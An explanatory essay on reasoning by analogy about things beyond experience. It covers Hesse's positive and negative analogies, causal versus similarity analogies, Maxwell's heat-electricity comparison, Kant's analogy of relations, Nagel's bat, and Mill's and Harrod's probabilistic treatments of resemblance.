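# Reasoning by analogy about things beyond experience: resemblance, shared causes, and what each supports

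## What is an argument from analogy?

An argument from analogy starts from a likeness between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. People use such arguments in law, medicine, science and daily life, and philosophers have studied them since Aristotle. People rely on them most when they cannot observe something directly. Nobody can visit the distant past, feel another person's pain or inspect a machine that has not been built, so thinking about such things usually begins with a comparison to something familiar.

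### The basic form

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the form comes down to three lines:

1. S is like T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something close to Q.

S is the *source*, the familiar thing the argument starts from (some writers call it the analogue). T is the *target*, the less known thing the argument is about. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. For example, whales resemble fish in many ways, and fish breathe through gills, but whales do not. The example comes from the philosopher John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*.

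### Morphine and meperidine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an argument from analogy in pharmacology. In 1934, Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their ability to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine (also called pethidine and later sold as Demerol), made mice hold their tails in an S-shaped curve that pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that the new drug might share morphine's narcotic effects too. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

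In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced a way of laying out such an argument in two columns, with the source in one, the target in the other, and corresponding features side by side. The names for the rows come from the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1921 work on probability.

| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | S-shaped tail in mice | S-shaped tail in mice |
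| | piperidine ring in the molecule | piperidine ring in the molecule |
| Negative analogy | comes from the opium poppy | comes from the laboratory |
| | does not relax spasms as atropine does | relaxes spasms as atropine does |
| Hypothetical analogy | relieves pain | relieves pain? |

The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities between source and target, and the *negative analogy* of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack. The *hypothetical analogy* is the one neutral feature the argument is about, here the relief of pain.

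Hesse's layout also separates two kinds of relation. *Horizontal relations* run across the table and link a feature of the source to the matching feature of the target by likeness or difference. For example, a horizontal relation links the S-shaped tail in morphine-treated mice to the S-shaped tail in meperidine-treated mice. *Vertical relations* run down a column and connect the features of one thing with each other. These are usually causal.

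The vertical relation in the morphine column is one of common cause. Morphine's action in the central nervous system produces both the stiff tail and the pain relief, so the tail is a sign of the process that dulls pain, not a cause of the relief. *Acute Submaximal Running Potentiates the Straub Tail Response to Meperidine*, a study in mice, treats the tail posture as an index of activity at mu-opioid receptors, which are proteins that morphine-like drugs bind to. Meperidine acts on these receptors by a mechanism similar to morphine's, according to *The Role of Adrenaline, Noradrenaline, and Cortisol*, a paper on the drug's painkilling and toxic effects. Schaumann knew nothing of these receptors, but he and the chemist Otto Eisleb described the tail posture as a visible sign of a central effect of the drug, so they already had the idea of a common cause in outline.

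The historical record is less clear-cut than the textbook example. *On pethidine* (Mather and Tucker, 2026) dates the compound to 1932 and the first paper on it to 1939. Eisleb and Schaumann wanted a substitute for atropine, a drug that relaxes spasms. Mather and Tucker describe the molecule they produced as "not obviously related" to morphine, whereas the encyclopedia calls the two structures similar. Both molecules contain a piperidine ring, but Schaumann did not explain the importance of this shared structure until 1940. The 1939 paper reports the loss of pain and the tail posture together, so it is unclear which he noticed first.

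If Mather and Tucker are right, the positive analogy contained few similarities when the inference was new, and the inference rested mostly on the tail posture. The posture was a good sign to rely on because Walther Straub, who described it in 1911, had reported that morphine produced it and that other alkaloids (the family of plant compounds that includes morphine) did not.

*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces a smaller table of Hesse's that shows why the vertical relations matter. The source is the Earth, the target is the Moon, and the question is whether humans live on the Moon. Both bodies are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The difference matters more than the similarity because humans need air. A simple count of one similarity and one difference would make the evidence look evenly balanced, because it leaves out how the features in the Earth's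 column depend on each other.

### Targets beyond experience

Schaumann could give his drug to an animal and observe the effect. Many targets cannot be tested this way, and the reason largely determines whether anyone can check the conclusion later.

Some targets are too far away to examine closely. Depressions on the Moon look like the beds of seas on Earth, and lines on Mars once looked to observers like canals. Astronomers later established that the Moon has no water-filled seas and Mars has no canals. Better instruments and spacecraft can thus let us check some remote targets, but no telescope can show stars whose light has not had time to reach the Earth.

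People can eventually observe targets that lie in the future or have yet to be built. For example, engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, because the equations for an ideal fluid have the same form as the equations for twisting. Once the structure stands, they can measure the stresses directly. But in both cases the check comes late, often after someone has had to act on the prediction.

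Conclusions about the past are harder to check. Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use such marks to identify their own work when several of them share a kiln, so researchers concluded that the ancient marks probably served the same purpose. Nobody can ask the Moche potters, but new finds could still strengthen or weaken the conclusion. Scholars dispute whether analogy is the only way to learn about the past in such cases.

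No one can observe another person's mind directly. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, held that analogy can nevertheless prove the existence of other people. Each person finds that some of their own acts go together with states of consciousness, and infers that similar acts in others go together with similar states. Keynes thought this argument better in one respect than nearly all other arguments from experience, because people seem to know directly that their own conscious states cause some of their acts. He also considered the objection that every connection a person has observed between consciousness and act is their own. He replied that this common feature is irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant to a forecast that all the evidence for it lies in the past. A sceptic can reject that judgment, and no independent check can settle the matter, because whatever other people do or report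 is more evidence of the kind the argument began with.

Finally, some targets could not possibly be observed. Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, call these inaccessible. Their main example is Hawking radiation, which theory predicts that black holes emit and which physicists study by experimenting on other systems that should behave similarly. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that experimenters can work only on the laboratory system, which cannot show them whether the theory of the black hole is true. Evans and Thébault accept that the target is out of reach but argue that this alone does not rule out knowledge of it, provided that independent lines of inductive reasoning support the step from source to target.

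### Conceptual and predictive uses

Every example so far has ended in a claim about what the target is like, but analogies can also be used without making such a claim. In *A causal approach to analogy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch distinguishes conceptual from predictive analogies and attributes part of the widespread distrust of analogy to confusion between the two.

Pietsch's example of a conceptual analogy is James Clerk Maxwell's comparison of electricity with heat in the 1850s, when the theory of heat was much better developed. Maxwell noticed that the laws for the steady flow of heat through a uniform material have the same mathematical form as the laws for attractions that weaken with the square of the distance. Replacing "centre of attraction" with "source of heat" and "potential" with "temperature" turns a solved problem about attraction into a solved problem about heat, and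 the exchange also works in reverse. Maxwell wanted a manageable way to think about electricity, and was not claiming that it is a kind of heat. The *conceptual use* of an analogy is to form a way of thinking about the target without yet saying what is true of it. Pietsch holds that such an analogy should be judged by whether it is fruitful, meaning that it lets people carry methods and results from one field to another.

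The *predictive use* of an analogy is to conclude that the target has some further feature. For example, a pharmacologist might test a drug on mice to find out whether it will cure people. The conclusion is either true or false, and it can be about the past, as it is with the Moche pots.

The same comparison can serve both uses, and it is easy to slip from one to the other. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks to make sense of the separate lines in the spectrum of light that a substance gives off. This was a conceptual use. They then used the comparison to make a prediction, and searched the spectra for the patterns of frequencies that such a vibrating object would produce. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way. The comparison had given the physicists something definite to look for, but that was no evidence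 that atoms vibrate like tuning forks.

### Resemblance and cause

Predictive analogies differ in the support they offer. In a *similarity analogy*, the support is how many features the source and target share, or how closely those features match. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He argued in 1749 that since pointed metal attracts the fluid, it would probably attract lightning too.

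A *causal analogy* rests on the claim that the cause of the feature in the source also operates in the target. Suppose a drug cures an infection in mice by killing the bacterium responsible. A doctor predicts that it will cure the infection in people because the same bacterium causes their illness and the drug should kill it there too.

Someone could argue in either way that meperidine relieves pain. A person who counted its resemblances to morphine would have found rather few, at least on Mather and Tucker's account of the chemistry. A person who took the tail posture as a sign of morphine's action on the nervous system needed only that one resemblance, plus the belief that the posture and the pain relief have the same cause. The two arguments have the same source, target and conclusion, but a critic would have to attack them at different points.

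### Plausible and probable

Arguments from analogy can also aim at conclusions of different strength. Calling a hypothesis *probable* gives it a degree of belief, which one can in principle write as a number. John Stuart Mill thought of analogy this way, holding that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion more probable. Calling a hypothesis *plausible* means that there is enough reason to take it seriously and test it. Plausibility is more than bare possibility but less than probability, and it need not come in degrees.

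Joseph Priestley's work on electricity in 1769 illustrates the weaker claim. He knew that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside it. A hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravitational force inside it, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that electrical force does too. Many other hypotheses fit what people knew about electricity at the time. The analogy gave a reason to pursue this one, and assigning it a probability would have added nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the meperidine inference the same way and advises keeping plausibility and probability separate, because nobody has a reliable method for converting one into the other.

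Writers sometimes treat an analogy both as evidence for a hypothesis and as a reason to test it. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then tested the hypothesis by seeing whether it could explain a large number of facts.

Plausibility was enough for Schaumann because he could go on to test the drug. It is worth much less when the target is another mind or a black hole, where no such test is available. Anyone who wants to call the conclusion probable in those cases needs further support from elsewhere.

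Meperidine was also like morphine in some respects and unlike it in others. In mice it relieved pain, but the animals became slightly excited instead of showing narcotic symptoms. One British manufacturer advertised it as having "little habit-forming tendency", but Mather and Tucker report that its morphine-like addictiveness soon became clear, first in Germany and then elsewhere. The three-line form fits all of these inferences equally well, so it cannot be used to distinguish those that held from those that failed. Hesse wanted the vertical relations to be causal, and Pietsch asks whether the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the prediction, but there is no generally accepted rule for when an analogical inference is valid.

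## Can an analogy let us think about something we cannot picture?

We can think about things we cannot picture, though it is natural to suppose otherwise. People understand many things in geometry without picturing them, and they can understand harder targets in the same way. An analogy with something familiar can therefore help even when it doesn't supply a picture of the target.

### Imagining and conceiving

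In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes distinguished imagining a thing from conceiving of it. When he imagines a triangle, he understands that it has three sides and also sees the three lines in his mind. He understands just as easily that a chiliagon is a figure with a thousand sides, but he cannot see those sides in the same way.

Descartes writes in the *Meditations* that when he thinks of a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand sides, he may still form a vague image of some many-sided figure. But he would form the same image if he were thinking of a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides, so the image doesn't help him find out how a chiliagon differs from other polygons.

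Someone who can conceive of a figure without picturing it can still easily work out its angles. Lines drawn from one corner of a regular polygon with n sides to the other corners cut it into n − 2 triangles, so its angles add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees. Each angle is therefore 179.64 degrees in a regular chiliagon (1,000 sides) and 179.964 degrees in a regular myriagon (10,000 sides), a difference too small for anyone's mental image to show.

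A chiliagon is hard to picture only because it has 1,000 sides. With a large enough sheet of paper, someone could draw one and count its sides. A four-dimensional cube is harder to picture because it cannot fit in the three-dimensional space we live in.

### The four-dimensional cube

A point that slides one unit in a straight line traces out a line segment. A segment that slides one unit at right angles to itself traces out a square, and a square that slides one unit at right angles to both of its directions traces out a cube. The next step is to slide the cube one unit at right angles to all three of its directions. We can work out what the result would be like even though we cannot picture it.

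Each slide leaves a copy of the old figure at the start and another at the finish, so the number of corners doubles. Each old edge also appears twice, and each old corner traces out one new edge as it moves. For example, a square has 4 corners and 4 edges, so a cube has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges.

| Figure | Dimensions | Corners | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Segment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
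| Square | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cube | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Four-dimensional cube | 4 | 16 | 32 |

The last row follows from a definition, so it doesn't rely on extending a pattern. We can label each corner of a square with two numbers, each 0 or 1: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A corner of a cube needs three such numbers, and a corner of an n-dimensional cube needs n. Each number can take two values, so there are 2ⁿ corners. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in exactly one number, so n edges meet at every corner. Multiplying n by 2ⁿ counts each edge twice, once from each end, so there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. When n is 4, this gives 16 corners and 4 × 8 = 32 edges.

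We used the square and the cube to guess how the pattern continues, and then used the addresses to make the guess exact. We can work out other properties in the same way. Pythagoras's theorem gives a distance of √n between opposite corners of an n-dimensional cube with sides of one unit. That distance is about 1.41 for a square, about 1.73 for a cube and exactly 2 for a four-dimensional cube.

Results about the four-dimensional cube also apply to a set of four on-off switches. The 16 possible settings correspond to the cube's corners, and the 32 pairs of settings that differ by one switch correspond to its edges. Getting from any setting to its opposite takes four flips, or a path along four edges. An engineer can work with these settings without picturing the cube.

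An image can even mislead us. Four discs of radius 1 fit into a square box with sides of length 4, one in each quarter, leaving a gap in the middle for a smaller disc. Eight balls of radius 1 fit into a cubic box in the same way, leaving a gap for a smaller ball. In n dimensions, the centre of each outer ball is √n from the centre of the box, so the largest ball that fits between them has radius √n − 1. This is about 0.41 in two dimensions and 0.73 in three. In four dimensions it is exactly 1, so the middle ball is as big as the others. In ten it is about 2.16, and the ball sticks out through the sides of the box, which are only 2 from the centre. Anyone who relied on the pictures in two and three dimensions would expect the outer balls always to hem in the middle one, whereas the calculation is the same in every dimension.

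### Kant on likeness of relations

Immanuel Kant asked how people can think about God, whom they can neither observe nor define in the complete way that mathematicians can define a four-dimensional cube. His *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783, in an English edition of 1912) describes a dilemma. If we think of God only in abstract terms, as a substance or a cause, we have nothing definite in mind. If we make the idea definite by adding understanding and will, we have to borrow them from ourselves. But the only understanding we know gets its material from the senses, and the only will we know depends on outside objects for its satisfaction. Kant took this objection from David Hume, who thought that belief in a personal God could not survive without such human features. In Hume's view, only a bare first cause would remain, and nothing would follow from it for religion or morals.

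Kant proposed that we speak only of how God is related to the world. He argued that when we call the world the work of a supreme understanding, we mean that it is related to its unknown cause as a watch is to a watchmaker, or a ship to a shipbuilder. He called this a "symbolical anthropomorphism" because it uses human terms without attributing human qualities to God.

Kant's definition of analogy fits this purpose. He defined it as "a perfect similarity of relations between two quite dissimilar things", whereas most people, he noted, take it to be an imperfect likeness between two things. He gave an example from law and mechanics. If I do something to another person, I give that person the right to do the same to me under the same conditions. If one body pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard. The two people are related in the same way as the two bodies, even though a right is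 nothing like a force.

Kant also wrote such analogies as proportions. In arithmetic, we can work out from 2 : 3 = 4 : x that x is 6. Kant's proportion is a : b = c : x, where a is the welfare of children, b is their parents' love, c is the welfare of humanity and x is the unknown thing in God that we call love. We cannot work out what this x is, only that it is related to human welfare as parental love is to the welfare of children. Kant insisted that it need not resemble any human feeling.

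Terra Polanco (2019), in *Analogy, technical reason, and living beings*, traces this contrast to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant says that three terms of a philosophical analogy give only the relation to the fourth, not the fourth itself. In ordinary life, we can often use that relation to start looking for the fourth term. For example, someone who finds melted wax knows that something melted it and can look for a fire or a patch of sunlight. Nobody can search for God in this way, so we have only the relation, and we can't conclude from it what God is like in himself.

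Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790, in an English edition of 1914) distinguishes concepts that can be shown directly by something we perceive or imagine from those that need what he calls a symbol. His example is a despotic state, which he represents by a hand-mill. The two objects are not alike, but we follow similar rules when we think about how each of them works. We first apply a concept to the mill, and then use the same rule to think about the state. According to Terra Polanco, the rule is that direction comes from outside, from the mill's designer or from the despot's will. A state under its own laws is more like a living body, whose organisation comes from within.

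Kant thought ordinary language was full of such symbols. We say that one claim is the "ground" of another, or that a conclusion "flows" from a premise, and we understand these words without picturing soil or water. He held that all our knowledge of God is symbolic in this way.

Commentators disagree about what "perfect similarity of relations" means. Terra Polanco takes it to mean that the same relation holds in both pairs. Zellini, in *On Kant's Definition of Analogy*, objects that this reading is inaccurate and cannot explain why Kant thought judgments in metaphysics have no meaning without an analogy behind them. On Zellini's reading, the two relations differ but have the same structural features, such as symmetry, transitivity and reflexivity. Being a neighbour is symmetric, because if I am your neighbour then you are mine, but being a mother is not. Being taller is transitive, because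 if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Reflexivity concerns whether a thing can stand in the relation to itself.

Requiring the two relations to be strictly identical would make an analogy imply too much. A watchmaker spends days working on metal that already exists, so saying that God stands in exactly that relation to the world would imply that God also spent days working on existing material. But the structural features alone tell us little. "Taller than" and "earlier than" share all three features, and knowing this teaches us little about time. Kant specified more, since he named the relation in the example of parental love as that of cause. How much an analogy can tell us therefore depends on how much of the relation we can state apart from the things it relates.

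### From heat to electricity

Maxwell could state the relation in full when he compared electricity with heat. He made the comparison in *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, a paper he read in 1855 and 1856, and it let him avoid two mistakes in the study of electricity. A physicist who works only with formulas loses sight of the phenomena, while one who adopts a hypothesis about what electricity is sees everything through it and tends to overlook facts that do not fit.

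Suppose a small source gives out heat at a steady rate Q inside a large block of uniform material. Once the flow is steady, heat crosses every sphere centered on the source at the same rate, Q. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the flow through each unit of area is Q/(4πr²). Heat flows from hot to cold, and the flow through each unit of area equals the material's conductivity, k, times the fall in temperature per unit of distance. The temperature must therefore fall by Q/(4πkr²) per unit of distance. Adding up these falls from distance r outward shows that the temperature at r is Q/(4πkr) above that of the distant material.

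An electric charge q in a uniform medium obeys formulas of the same shape, given here in modern symbols.

| Heat | Electricity |
|---|---|
| source giving out heat at rate Q | charge q |
| conductivity of the material, k | permittivity of the medium, ε |
| temperature: Q/(4πkr) | potential: q/(4πεr) |
| fall in temperature per unit of distance: Q/(4πkr²) | strength of the electric field: q/(4πεr²) |

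Maxwell matched the strength of the attraction with the flow of heat. In a uniform material the flow is k times the fall in temperature, so matching the attraction with the fall in temperature instead would differ only by a constant.

If a closed surface is at the same temperature all over and nothing inside it gives out or absorbs heat, the inside must settle at the same temperature as the surface, because a hotter spot would keep losing heat with nothing to replace it. No heat then flows inside. Exchanging the terms gives the electrical case. If a closed surface is at the same potential all over and contains no charge, the potential inside is the same everywhere, so there is no electric force there. This is why a closed metal box shields its contents from charges outside it.

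Maxwell was careful to claim little for his analogy between heat flow and electrical attraction. Physicists at the time supposed that heat passes between neighbouring parts of a material, while electrical attraction acts between distant bodies. Maxwell wrote that if we knew only the formulas, nothing would distinguish the two. But other facts do distinguish them. For example, a steady flow of heat needs a continuous supply, whereas a charge at rest needs none. In a later passage, reprinted in Superphysics' *Experiment 17*, Maxwell wrote that the analogy has limits "beyond which we must not attempt to push it". The shared equations do not by themselves show that electricity will share any further feature of heat.

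Maxwell went on to replace heat with a fluid he described as imaginary. Tripodi and Ruta (2024), in *Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics*, collect the relevant passages. Maxwell put a source of fluid in the place of each particle of positive electricity and let the fluid's pressure stand for the potential. He could also vary the resistance the fluid met from place to place, to represent how different materials affect the electrical influence between charged bodies. He said that he was making no assumption about the physical nature of electricity, and was not trying to establish a physical theory of a subject in which he had "hardly made a single experiment". He thought the main merit of a temporary theory was that it guides experiment without getting in the way of the true theory when that appears.

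Heimann (1970), in *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation*, argues that Maxwell took lines of force to represent a real physical state, even though he did not discuss what that state was. If so, the disclaimer did not cover the lines of force, and Maxwell was using a fictional fluid to think about something he considered real.

### Are such conceptions empty?

Maxwell could leave open what electricity is because he had equations and could do experiments, but neither is available to someone who describes God by analogy. In the early eighteenth century, three churchmen in Ireland argued about whether such an analogy means anything.

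In a sermon published in 1709, William King, Archbishop of Dublin, addressed the old puzzle of how we can be free to act otherwise if God already knows what we will do. King answered that we do not know what God's faculties are in themselves. We see certain effects in the world and name their cause after the powers we would need to produce them. He concluded that God's "foreknowledge" is not the same kind of thing as ours, so we cannot assume that it conflicts with freedom as ours might. King compared such words to a map, which is only paper and ink. We can learn a lot about a country from a map as long as we do not assume that the country is made of the same materials.

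Kant later reasoned in much the same way. He compared the order of the world with the products of human reason and called the unknown cause of that order "reason" without claiming that this cause resembles human reason.

Peter Browne, Bishop of Cork, tried to strengthen this position in *The Procedure, Extent, and Limits of Human Understanding* (1728) by distinguishing analogy from metaphor. People who speak of God's hand are using a metaphor, because nothing in God really corresponds to a hand. Speaking of God's knowledge is an analogy, because something in God does correspond to human knowledge, though we cannot form any direct idea of what it is.

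The philosopher George Berkeley thought that this view conceded everything to the atheist. In the fourth dialogue of his *Alciphron* (1732), a freethinker called Lysicles reports it with approval. Lysicles says that if "knowledge" and "goodness" apply to God only in a sense that nobody understands, then denying that they apply in any known sense is the same as denying that they apply at all. Nothing about conscience or worship follows from the existence of such a God, so an atheist can agree that he exists.

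Berkeley's own answer comes from Crito, one of the believers in the dialogue. Crito accepts that talk of God's finger or God's anger is metaphorical. But he argues that knowledge is a perfection and implies no defect, so it belongs to God in the proper sense, without the limits it has in us. Because we have some knowledge ourselves, we have a real, though inadequate, notion of God's. Crito denies that we are like someone born blind hearing about colours.

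Browne replied in 1733 that this makes God's knowledge the same kind of thing as human knowledge, only greater. Berkeley could accept that, but Kant could not, because it requires a likeness between God and ourselves as well as a likeness of relations. So Berkeley's solution does not help anyone who wants to think about a target without assuming anything about its nature.

The objection is sound against King but not against every analogy of this kind, because its force depends on which inferences someone is still willing to draw. If "God foreknows that I will lie" still implies that I will lie, and that God's knowledge was fixed before I was born, then the puzzle about freedom returns. If it no longer implies these things, King needs to say what it does imply. He could have answered, for example, that God's knowledge is not located in time and so does not come before the act. That claim would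 be definite enough for critics to examine. An appeal to our ignorance protects the doctrine from objections only by removing what "foreknows" normally implies.

### A test for a usable conception

This suggests a test of whether an analogy has given us a usable conception of its target. If it has, we should be able to set the picture aside and still ask new questions about the target, work out consequences, and say what would show that we were wrong.

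The four-dimensional cube passes the test easily. We can ask how many edges it has and derive the answer, and anyone who answered 30 could find the mistake by listing the pairs of corners that edges connect. Maxwell's analogy passes even if we leave out the heat and the fluid. It lets us ask what happens when the material between two charges changes, and it implies that there is no electric force inside a closed, empty conductor. An experimenter who found such a force would have shown that the two sets of laws do not match. King's map also passes, because a traveller can measure a distance on it and discover on the road that the map was wrong. But the traveller knows which features of the map to rely on, and King gave no such guide for foreknowledge.

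A conception can pass this test and still be false. Maxwell mentions an old analogy in which light bends as it enters glass or water just as a small particle's path bends when strong forces act on it in a narrow space. People long took this analogy for the true explanation, but it holds only for the light's direction, not its speed. According to the particle theory, light should travel faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. People could discover the error because the conception had definite consequences. Maxwell thought that physicists could still safely use the analogy for problems about direction.

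Kant's idea of God passes only in part. It gives people a reason to look for order in nature, which Kant thought could only help their inquiries. If they turn out to be wrong about the order they expect in a particular case, that does not count against the claim about God, because the claim has no consequences of its own for what we will observe. Kant would not have seen this as a defect. He allowed the word "knowledge" here only if it means a practical guide to what the idea should be for us, and not a theory of what God is, so the idea can be useful without being evidence about God's nature.

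### What relations leave out

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) describes a target about which we can know many relations and still not know what its experience is like. Most bats find their way by sending out high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. If the object is twice as far away, the echo takes twice as long. We can compare this with the way we judge distance by sight, and the comparison gives predictions that experimenters can check. For example, a bat should treat an artificially delayed echo as coming from a more distant object.

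Nagel argued that none of this tells us what the experience is like for the bat. Imagination does not help much either. He could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic, but this would tell him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat. He also warned that the phrase "what it is like" is misleading, because here it means how it is for the bat itself, not "what it resembles in our own experience". He thought comparisons between the senses, such as saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet, were of little use.

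Some philosophers think an experience consists entirely in the role it plays in perceiving, remembering and acting, so a complete account of that role would leave nothing out. Nagel thought this sort of account might describe the structure of perception but would still leave something out. Maxwell's analogy also left out what electricity is, but physicists could do their calculations without knowing that. If Nagel is right, the omission is worse in the case of the bat, because the account leaves out what we were asking about.

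## Why is resemblance alone weak evidence?

Having a way to think about a target doesn't show what the target is actually like. A similarity analogy is the simplest way to infer that, because it lists shared features without needing a theory of why they go together. Such a list can give some support to a conclusion, but counting the likenesses isn't enough to judge how much, because that depends on which ones are listed, how they got on the list and whether they are relevant to the conclusion.

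### Mill's case for resemblance

John Stuart Mill carefully defended arguments from resemblance in 1843. Suppose that A has some feature, such as being inhabited, and we want to know whether B has it too. We believe the feature depends on some other property of A, but we don't know which. We first rule out every property we know to be irrelevant. Any of the remaining properties might be the one that matters, so each one that B shares makes it more likely that B has the feature.

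Suppose ten candidate causes remain, exactly one produces the feature, and we have no reason to favour any of them. If B shares three of the ten, the chance that it shares the actual cause is 3 in 10. If it shares nine, the chance rises to 9 in 10. We can reason like this without knowing the cause, but we must assume that there is one and that it is on our list.

Mill treated differences in the same way, counting each one that might matter against the conclusion and weighing them against the resemblances. He argued that if we have observed B at length and found that it agrees with A in nine out of ten known properties, the odds are nine to one that B has any further property of A that results from its more basic ones. For example, a botanist who finds a new plant that closely resembles a known species can expect the parts she has not yet examined to agree to about the same extent. Mill thought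 this reasonable because botanists already know a great deal about plants. He thought such arguments were strong only when the two cases are very similar.

### Harrod's urn

In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod gave Mill's proportion a mathematical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It treats each property of the source as a ball in an urn, white if the target shares the property and black if it does not. The properties we already know about are the balls drawn so far.

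Suppose we draw ten balls at random from a large urn and nine are white. If only half the balls in the urn were white, we would draw nine or more white ones only about 1 per cent of the time. So it is reasonable to think that most of the balls are white, and that the next one, which stands for the property we want to know about, will probably be white too.

Drawing a few white balls in a row from an urn is weak evidence that the rest are white. If only 60 per cent of the balls were white, six draws would still all be white about 5 per cent of the time. The number of balls left in the urn hardly matters, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. This reasoning assumes that the draws are random.

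### Life on the planets

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785; modernised edition 2006), argued from the resemblance between the Earth and Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. Like the Earth, these planets all go round the Sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravitation. Some turn on an axis, so they must have day and night, and some have moons that light them when the Sun is down. Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures of various kinds inhabit them.

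Reid was cautious about analogy in general. He warned that people naturally see more similarity than there is. Ancient anatomists, for example, seldom dissected human bodies and made many mistakes by relying on four-legged animals. He also rejected a popular comparison between a person weighing motives and a pair of scales. Some medieval philosophers had concluded from it that a hungry ass between two equally inviting bundles of hay would starve, because scales with equal weights do not move. Reid thought the comparison was one of the closest anyone could find between matter and mind, but still too weak to support any conclusion.

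Mill considered the case for life on other planets and accepted that their likenesses to the Earth outweighed the differences. Some planets seemed to have air, clouds and snow at the poles, and they differed from the Earth mainly in degree, for example in how much light and heat they received. But astronomers knew only a small fraction of the planets' properties, so Mill gave the argument hardly any weight.

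The philosopher Susan Stebbing was milder. In 1933 she called Reid's argument "suggestive" and "not unplausible", because Reid concludes only that the planets *may* have inhabitants. She and Mill can both be right, since the likenesses may have made life on the planets worth looking for without making it probable. Mill thought that even a faint analogy could be very useful if it suggested an experiment.

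Harrod's urn helps to show where Reid's argument goes wrong. Astronomers in 1785 could study the planets only through their light and movements, so Reid's list contains orbits, sunlight, rotation, moons and gravity, but nothing about the temperature of the ground or the chemistry of the air. In Harrod's terms, all his balls came from one corner of the urn. Every likeness on Reid's list is still correct, but we now know that the surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead and that Jupiter and Saturn have no solid surface.

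### How many features is "has a moon"?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a more basic difficulty with both Mill's proportion and Harrod's urn, which is that nobody can say how many balls there are. Its version of Reid's argument compares the Earth with Mars and lists four likenesses. Both planets orbit the Sun, have at least one moon, turn on an axis and are subject to gravity. (Reid could not have known about the moons of Mars, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877.)

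Suppose we add two differences, that Mars is colder and has thinner air. We can then describe the moons in several accurate ways.

| How we describe the moons | Likenesses | Differences | Share of features in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planets have a moon | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Both have a moon, which is smaller than the planet, shines by reflected sunlight, follows an elliptical orbit and keeps one face towards the planet | 8 | 2 | 80% |
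| The Earth has one moon and Mars has two; the Earth's is round and those of Mars are lumpy | 3 | 4 | 43% |

On Mill's rule, the chance that Mars shares another feature of the Earth ranges from 43 to 80 per cent across the rows, although the facts about the planets are the same in each. Anyone could raise the figure further by continuing to split features.

Some likenesses also follow from others. A planet that orbits the Sun gets light from it, and gravity keeps it in orbit, so three of the likenesses on Reid's list amount to little more than one.

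Counting only basic, independent properties usually adds little. Mill had something like this restriction in mind when he distinguished a thing's "ultimate" properties from those that result from them. He thought that if B shared all of A's ultimate properties, it would certainly have the feature in question. But we can find out which properties of a planet are basic only by learning how planets work, and once we know that, we can usually reason directly from it.

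### Who draws up the list?

Even if we agreed on how to count similarities and differences, the ones we counted would not be a random sample, because someone arguing for a conclusion will look for similarities and a critic will look for differences.

The choice of source introduces another bias before anyone lists similarities. Psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012) report in *Analogical Reasoning* that people are usually reminded of cases with similar objects and settings, and much less often of cases with a similar underlying pattern. A source often comes to mind because it looks like the target, so the resemblance found afterwards is unsurprising.

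Suppose we describe a target by ten yes-or-no features and compare it with something unrelated that has a one-half chance of matching each feature. It will match nine or more features only about 1 per cent of the time. But if we search through a hundred unrelated things for the best match, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one will match nine or more. That match would look impressive to anyone who did not know about the other ninety-nine, but it would not help us predict an eleventh feature.

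The same habit makes people overlook better sources. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a difficult puzzle, which only 10 per cent solved unaided. About 30 per cent solved it if they had first read a story on a different subject with a similar solution. When the experimenters suggested using the story, the figure rose to about 90 per cent. Most people remembered the story but had not noticed that it was relevant.

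### Swans and line segments

In 1964, the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of a perfect structural match that supports no inference. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour usually gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that line segments of the same length probably do too.

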